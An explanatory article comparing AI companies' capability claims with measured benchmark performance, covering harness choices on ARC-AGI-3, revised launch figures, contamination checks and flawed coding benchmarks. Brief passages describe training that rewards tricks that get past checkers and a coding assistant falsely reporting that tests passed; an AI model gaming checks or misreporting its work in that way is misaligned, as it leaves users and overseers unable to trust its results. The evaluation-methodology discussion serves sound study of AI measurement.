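# Claims about AI capability compared with measured performance of language models

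## What the gap is and how it can be measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The companies that build these models regularly make capability claims, which are public statements that a model can do something. A claim can be a score, a description or a forecast, and many compare the model with a human expert. Critics reply that the models match patterns and make things up. Both sides can cite real results, and much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "performance" for different measurements.

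Most of the numbers in the dispute come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models.

### How training can produce both recall and method

Language models are first trained to predict text. Engineers collect an enormous body of text (OpenAI, for example, lists publicly available information on the internet among the data for its GPT-5.6 model) and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every candidate for the next one. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 90% and about 4.6 when p is 1%. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that the penalty on the same text would be slightly smaller.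 It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

Training penalizes a model based on its prediction, regardless of how the model arrived at it, so it can produce both recall and general procedures. The first line of a national anthem appears in the data thousands of times in identical form, so storing it is an easy way to predict it. But there are 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another, and most of them will appear rarely or never. A workable method for adding covers them all and takes up far less room than a table of answers. There are also many possibilities in between, such as a shortcut that works on problems common in the training text and fails on others. A correct answer alone does not show which of these produced it.

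At this point the model only continues text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Developers train it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers until it follows instructions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually go through another round of training. The model attempts problems whose results can be checked, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. This favors methods that carry over to new problems, but also any trick that gets past the checker.

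Outsiders can seldom look at a model's training data, so it is hard for them to rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in that data. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), finds that the most capable models are among the least transparent.

### Three gaps that share a name

When people say that a model falls short of the claims made about it, they may mean any of three gaps. The replication gap is between the advertised score and the score an independent evaluator gets on the same test. The conditions gap is between performance under the best conditions (maximum reasoning effort, tools, several attempts) and what an ordinary user gets by typing a request once. The usefulness gap is between a test score and work that somebody can use without redoing it.

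Suppose a company advertises that its model scores 90% on a test of 400 bookkeeping questions. An outside laboratory reruns the test with the company's settings, and the model gets 356 right, or 89%. The replication gap is one point, so the company's claim was accurate. But those settings include a calculator and unlimited time. The version that clerks use answers quickly and without tools, and it scores 72%, a conditions gap of 17 points. An accounting firm then gives the model, at its best settings, whole month-end closings, each with twelve steps about as hard as the test questions. One wrong step means the closing must be redone. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free closing is 0.89 to the twelfth power, or about 25%, so the firm would have to redo about three closings in four.

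Real measurements show a similar pattern, though assuming independent errors overstates the drop. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Besides ordinary accuracy, the paper reports a strict score, which is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it tries each of the four variants four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single attempts and had a strict score of 63.0%. Independent errors at that rate would have produced a strict score of about 23%, but the model's failures were concentrated on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes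 got right.

This strict score also depends heavily on reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at the highest. Someone who reads about the higher score but uses the model at low effort will feel misled, with some justification. In its safety card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots scores across effort levels instead of giving a single score, so readers can at least see this part of the conditions gap.

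Google's Android team publishes two figures that show the usefulness gap unusually clearly. In the September 2026 results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, GPT-6 Astra's attempts at 30 tasks got 82.2% of the way to a complete solution on average, but the model fully solved 28.0% (with so few tasks, the uncertainty range is about 13% to 42%). How useful a partial solution is depends on how hard it is to find and fix the rest. Legal work looks no easier. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score, 41.4%, on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a vendor's own benchmark that judges whether a model can carry a client's matter through to a usable product.

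None of these gaps necessarily means that the company overstated what its model can do. If the laboratory in the bookkeeping example had used software that cut off long answers, it might have reported 60%, and the advertised figure would have been the better guide. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed the harness, the software around a model in a test. The change let the model keep its earlier reasoning and a compressed record of past moves. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but a test in which the model loses its plan after every move is a poor measure of what it can do. Low scores therefore need the same checking as high ones, including a check on elicitation, the effort that testers make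 to bring out a model's best performance.

### Pattern matching, hallucination and confabulation

Pattern matching here means answering from resemblance to training examples instead of by a procedure that would also work on unfamiliar cases. Kelly and colleagues found a clear form of it in about 8% of wrong answers, where a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a riddle whose key condition the testers had changed. Image generators show it even more clearly. Watches in advertisements traditionally show 10:10, and *It's Always 10:10* (2026) found three generators that drew every dial at that time even when the prompt requested another. One of them, MAI Image 2.5, got 9 out of 9 images right when the testers attached a reference image, so it could place the hands elsewhere but did not do so from a written request alone.

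A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a court case with a realistic name and docket number that no court ever heard. Training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance are part of the cause. A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in what the model knows or did. The term comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events without intending to deceive. A coding assistant confabulates if it reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them. Repeating a popular myth from the training text is a hallucination but not a confabulation, because there was no gap to fill.

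Pattern matching differs from the other two because it describes how an answer was produced and leaves open whether the answer is true, which it often is. A test score is therefore a poor way to judge whether a model "really reasons". Some people who ask that question want to know whether there is understanding or experience behind the words, which no benchmark can determine.

Stanford HAI uses "general reasoning" for the ability to work through new kinds of problem from rules and evidence, without leaning on specialist knowledge or remembered patterns. Whether a model does this is a narrower question that can be answered with a perturbation test. The test changes the names and numbers in problems the model solves, keeps the method of solution the same, and checks whether accuracy holds. If accuracy goes from 95% to 94%, the model has something that works like a procedure, at least over that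 range of changes. If it drops to 60%, much of the original score probably came from the problems' resemblance to familiar ones, though the new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder, which lowers people's accuracy too. The result is a matter of degree and applies only to the kind of problem tested.

### From parrots and sparks to 2026

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, gave the skeptical position its slogan. The paper described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. People remember the parrot, but much of the paper dealt with other worries, including energy use and bias in the training data.

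Two years later, a team at Microsoft Research led by Sébastien Bubeck tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine and law. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" reported that the model could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, but also recorded failures in arithmetic and planning. The public never had access to that version, so outsiders could not rerun the tests, and the replication gap for the claim is unknown.

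Optimists now have much stronger evidence than they had in 2023. Kelly and colleagues list some of it: a gold-medal performance at the world finals of collegiate programming, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and a formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. A model cannot recall a solution that nobody had written down. A skeptic can still say that such proofs recombine known methods (as most human proofs do), or that a proof checker discards failed attempts, so the public sees the system's best results but learns little about how often it achieves them. The second objection seems easier to test to skeptics and optimists alike.

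Even skeptics disagree about whether language models are "stochastic parrots". In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the 2021 paper, Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and points to updates published in 2026 by Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it. Mitchell denies in the title of her update that AI is a stochastic parrot. Other critics accept that the models are capable but object to what companies are doing with them. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, for example, the mathematician Marco Gualtieri (2026) welcomes "an increasingly adept mechanical assistant for reasoning, proof, and verification" but accuses the AI companies of trying to privatize scientific inquiry.

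Some people between the camps use the models daily but don't trust them very far. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician, describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* asking them for references, code, counterexamples and proofs, and says that they "still need considerable supervision". When an argument looks promising, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find the mistake, then reads the argument critically. Idrissi doesn't take the models' agreement as proof that the argument is correct, but finds that their objections often save time.

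### Uneven ability

Supervision is hard because a model's strengths are a poor guide to its weaknesses. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", a phrase that VentureBeat (2026) credits to Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work. The standard illustration comes from Stanford HAI. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. Yet in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

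The contrast is between two different systems, since the top clock reader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It is also out of date. The Decoder reported that the best model scored 13.3% when ClockBench appeared in September 2025. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a year later GPT-5.6 Sol led with 66.7%, against 90.7% for people. The gap between the best model and people thus shrank from 76 percentage points to 24. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the top score may well be higher now.

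Illingworth argues that anybody can make labeled clock pictures in any quantity, so the gap closed once somebody turned it into a benchmark. That is plausible, but it leaves open what the models learned. In an earlier experiment cited by Stanford HAI, researchers trained models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar clock styles but still failed on real photographs and distorted dials. A rising score could again reflect improvement on familiar styles alone.

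The easy prompts of Kelly and colleagues are better evidence of unevenness within a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score of 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic families and 69.9% on vision. Cutting its reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42.4 points on the first and only 3.1 on the second, so writing out more steps does little for a model that has misread the picture. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from a harder visual test. One photograph shows a long library shelf, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. The gaps already on the shelf are wide enough, but Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all got the question wrong three times out of three. Elorian picked its examples to make the point, so they illustrate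 the kind of error but don't show how common it is.

*Humanity's First Exam* is biased toward model failures because it includes only prompts that at least one model got wrong during development. People also make more mistakes on these prompts than the word "easy" suggests. On the original prompt of each family in the final set, a single human rater was right 90.8% of the time, while the top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right over the whole set. In the larger pool of candidate prompts, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solve. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people, but the models did worst on them.

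## Benchmark scores, independent reruns and audits

Before a company announces a benchmark score, its testers choose a version of the model, a level of reasoning effort, a harness (the software around the model), a number of attempts and a grader. The company then chooses which of the resulting scores to announce. Most of these choices change a score by a few points, but the harness can change it by much more. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test, depending on what the harness allowed it to remember.

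### How a headline score is made

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 3, 2026), lists about 40 results, and its footnotes disclose many of the choices behind them.

Scores listed under one model name can come from different versions of the model. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, the interface that programmers use, and warns that ChatGPT may answer slightly differently because its instructions and tools are different. The column for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, describes the model in the API and in the coding tool Codex, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary chat. On two tests, the figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable models come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Safeguards can lower a score because a model that refuses a question cannot get it right. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry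 tests because they refused most of the questions.

OpenAI reported the highest score achieved at any reasoning effort level. The same table gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which comes from only one effort level because there was little time for testing, as ARC Prize explains in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The table may therefore compare the best of several Astra runs with a single Claude Opus 5 run.

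OpenAI also lifted the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol on ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the coding test FrontierCode, it gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid creating too many test files. These instructions seem fair enough, since Codex users get similar ones and OpenAI says it did not tune them to the test.

Extra attempts help some models more than others. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴), so it evidently kept failing the same tasks.

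Open-ended answers are harder to grade than numerical ones. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.4, grade the open-ended medical answers in HealthBench Professional, and then adjusted the scores for length. OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, gives partial credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra's 72.6% is not the share of tasks it completed. Anthropic modified some of that test's tasks and grading for its report on Fable 5.1, whereas OpenAI used the official settings for Claude. The two companies can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

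Publishing the best of several results raises the reported score even when no setting is better than another. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 200 questions right, whatever its effort level. The score from one run has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of six runs will average about 64.4%, because the highest of six draws from a bell curve is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Readers may mistake the four extra points for ability, but an outside laboratory that runs the test once will usually not reproduce them.

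The measured gap between Astra and Sol also depends on the test. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. On the Intelligence Index, which the independent firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, with three Claude models ahead of both. OpenAI also published these index results. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the firm found gains on long knowledge-work tasks and losses elsewhere, including on banking support and long-context reasoning.

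### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 hand-made games that come without instructions. The player, whether a person or a model, has to find out what each action does, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. Its human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. The scoring compares a model's number of actions with this baseline, so a model that completes a level after many unnecessary actions earns less than one that completes it directly. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved half the games. At least two people without special training solved each game, but OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

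ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which lets a model keep its notes from one request to the next but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve hidden reasoning between requests and replace older material in long conversations with a summary, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in each harness, on "semi-private" games that it does not publish.

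| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (to nearest $100) | Adapter cost (to nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

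With its memory intact, Astra gained little from extra reasoning effort. The Next Web noted that the adapter run with no reasoning beat the best Standard run by 34 points. The small differences among the adapter scores probably mean nothing, since ARC Prize tests each setting once and does not average over runs, so they don't show that "high" effort works better than "max". In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort, which is more surprising. One possible explanation is that a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in visible notes, which that harness keeps.

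The adapter runs produced better results and also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. Each of the twelve runs still exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's testing policy. They cost about $358,000 in total, so few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment. The human testers cost much less. They were paid $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each completed game, or about $12.78 per attempted game before the bonuses.

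At max effort in the adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The baseline excludes everyone who failed to finish a level, which makes the result more impressive. But Astra could keep written notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

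The recordings also show that Astra invented a compact shorthand for the state of each game and for its plans, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to one of the moving parts. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including a maze solver that it extended when guards and patrols appeared. Recalling a solution would not produce this kind of behavior, and the games were new in any case.

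ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The foundation points out that the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", while OpenAI was already talking about an AGI era.

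### What each harness measures

The foundation had good reason to start with a minimal harness, because a programmer who knows a game can build the solution into the software, and the score would reflect the programmer's intelligence. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

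In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, which the model normally keeps, after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each time from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI retains its models' reasoning during training and in ChatGPT and Codex. In OpenAI's tests on the public games, turning on retention and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

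The foundation largely accepted the argument, although it came from a company that had just lost the top place to Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general settings fair if every API customer can use them, but still rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

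An earlier diagnosis of why models fail these games now looks less certain. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize concluded that the models noticed local effects without grasping the rules behind them, mistook new games for familiar ones, and could finish a level without learning how the game worked. A player that forgets its plans after each move would make some of the same mistakes. It is unclear how much the missing memory explains, because OpenAI reran Sol, not GPT-5.5, and its argument concerned the settings for its own models, not Claude's. Other errors look like pattern matching under any harness. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout.

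The Standard harness shows how models compare when each has the same bare interface and must decide for itself what to write down. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a ChatGPT or Codex user gets. Both results are useful, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The most widely repeated comparison in September set Astra's 99.9% from the adapter against Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table lists the two scores side by side and explains the difference only in a footnote, and The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

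The choice of harness can change which company is ahead. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter but 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% with an adapter to 49.8% in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Fable 5.2, and has no column for the harness. Somebody who reads only that list would put OpenAI first and miss Anthropic's lead of about 11 points in the Standard harness.

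A good harness can also greatly raise a weaker model's score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so they still have them when the conversation grows too long. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard within a nine-hour limit. That is higher than Astra's Standard score, though the two tests may have used different games. Frieder built this harness for the competition, so under Chollet's rule the score applies to the whole system, not to the model alone. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, not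 to any single component.

### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, then withdrew it and restored it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The copies listed Astra's rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination test as 4.2% between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m., 2% at 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the following evening. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

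Claude Fable 5.1's reported score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI's page has since returned to 87.8%. The embargoed draft that journalists received gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.9%. Those figures match the max and high rows of ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI seems simply to have switched to the row with the higher score. Some changes helped competitors, such as those on HealthBench Professional, where Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

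OpenAI told Fortune that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said that companies can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions, a practice known as benchmaxxing, and that "it's better for their marketing". They also complained that the technical report on Astra gives almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items.

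The missing number of test items matters because, with 200 items, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be four or five answers, which chance could easily produce. With 5,000 items it would be 110 answers, and something in the test must have changed. The rates for Astra and Sol fell and rose together, which suggests a change of settings or grading rather than random noise, but outsiders can't tell which. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising, since the model version, harness and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score, which would have settled most of the argument over Astra.

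Sol's score on a new test of software attacks went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI later changed it back to 5.5%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the lower score is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort would not face, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The company had told Fortune that the higher score came from a reasoning level it does not sell for Sol. The lower score probably understates what Sol can do, and it makes Astra's progress look larger.

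In 2025, reports accused Meta of boosting Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the one it released. Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Swapping the model is worse than choosing a favorable harness, because users can reproduce a harness but can't access an unreleased model.

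### How testers detect contamination

A company can choose its version, harness and grader fairly and still get an inflated score if the model's training data included the test. One way to check is to compare the model's scores on questions that were public before its training ended with its scores on equally difficult questions written afterward. If it does much better on the older questions, it has probably memorized some of them.

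OpenAI compared Astra's performance on old and new software flaws because of concerns that the model had seen the old ones. Astra scored 100% on the established ExploitBench and 39.0% on a new version, which OpenAI built from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all from June to August 2026. The 61-point drop does not measure contamination, because the new items may be harder, and OpenAI says that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. The new items are still useful for comparing models, and Astra did far better on them than Sol, even if Sol is credited with its 11.5%. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have remembered.

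Keeping questions secret is another safeguard, but testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's previous competition, acknowledges that this creates some risk for the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The foundation requires companies not to retain the data, replaces its benchmarks roughly once a year and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so models should do better on the semi-private ones. However, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the Standard harness. This may be chance, because there are only 25 public games and a single game can be worth four percentage points.

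Testers can also ask a model to recite test material from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes doing this for a coding test whose problems come from public software projects. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to draw out anything that three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had memorized about it. Further models judged how specific each response was and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution.

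All three models could recite parts of the test. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem's description and the official fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. A model cannot deduce such details from an identification number, so it must have seen them before. Recitation is weaker evidence of how much this exposure affected the scores, because a model may recite a solution it could have worked out anyway, or benefit from having seen a problem it can no longer recite.

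### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability from 2024 until early 2026. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained too many unfair problems. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem.

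By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To check whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common defect, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the problem description didn't include. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three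 at once, and the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had chosen because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole test. If all of these were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 83.6%. The best models at the time scored less than three points below that, so the flawed problems would account for most of the 19 points they missed.

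Contamination had the opposite effect, raising scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had not seen the answers would have failed most of these problems, so gains near the top of the scale increasingly reflected exposure to the test. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same.

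OpenAI competes with the other companies on this leaderboard, but its evidence also implicated its own model. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, has reached a similar view, and its *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, and OpenAI's audit suggests that this estimate was too low.

Epoch's experience also shows how much work a fair rerun takes. It deletes the later history of each software project from the test computer so that a model cannot look up the human solution. It leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines. Companies have left out different ones. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 problems and Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. These omissions probably make little difference, but Epoch's scores rose significantly when it upgraded its harness, the computing environments and the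 token limits in February 2026. Part of any gap between its older results and the companies' higher scores therefore came from Epoch's software, not from exaggeration by the companies.

### Faulty answer keys and benchmark validity

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks, as the replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the test. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers examined separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). The engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

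If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model's score of 80.3% means that it passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Part of the explanation is that some broken tests are too lenient. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks the main problem was weak tests that let an incomplete solution pass. (Even with better tests, a passing solution is not necessarily one that a project's maintainers would accept.) The pass rate thus reflects both false successes and false failures, and adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct it.

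Faulty grading is especially harmful when scores are high. A few bad questions hardly matter when models solve 20% of a test, but they may account for most of the remaining failures when models solve 80%. The ranking of the best models can then depend on which of them happens to use a function name that the tests require but the question doesn't state, and a plateau in scores may be due to errors in the answer key.

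Weak methods are common across AI benchmarks, not just in coding tests. In November 2025 a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute published *Measuring What Matters*, for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They examined whether each benchmark measures what it claims to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Around half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. Only 16% used statistical methods when comparing models, so in most cases a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

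The reviewers again give examples of both underestimating and overestimating a model's ability. If a logic puzzle also requires a complicated answer format, a model can solve the puzzle but get the format wrong, which makes it look worse at logic than it is. If a model passes a multiple-choice medical exam, people may conclude that it has a doctor's expertise, although the exam covers only a small part of a doctor's work. Correcting the answer key would not help with either problem.

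## Public statements and forecasts checked against events

Readers can check a company's public statement about AI by recording its exact words and date, deciding what would make it true, and comparing that with what happened. By this test, the companies' best-known statements from 2025 do poorly, but their boldest claims from 2026, which concern mathematics, are true.

### Scoring a statement

Small changes in wording can decide whether a forecast is judged correct. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Fortune (2025) stated in a photo caption that AI would be writing all code by then. The caption turned out to be false, but the error should be attributed to Fortune, because Amodei's "may" is consistent with almost any outcome.

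A correct forecast deserves more credit when other people expected the opposite. Forecasters can measure this credit in bits by dividing the probability one person gave the actual outcome by the probability another gave it, then taking the base-2 logarithm. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an audit by the AI safety group Redwood Research, interprets another of Amodei's forecasts as giving about 65% to something that did not happen on time. That leaves 35% for the actual outcome, so a doubter who had given it 80% would gain log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Someone who is 99% sure that copyright lawsuits will continue, when everyone else is 95% sure, gains 0.06 bits if they do, about a twentieth as much.

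The choice of statements matters as much as the scoring. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* scores twelve forecasts about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nine of the other ten expected too much of AI. Taylor warns of a selection effect: the people who make notable short-term predictions mostly expect AI to be impressive. The sample may therefore overstate how much forecasters in general exaggerate. Critics also have a reason to save the worst forecasts and little reason to record dull ones that came true.

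Scoring every forecast on a list written in advance avoids much of this problem. The AI Futures Project created AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and checked its numerical forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

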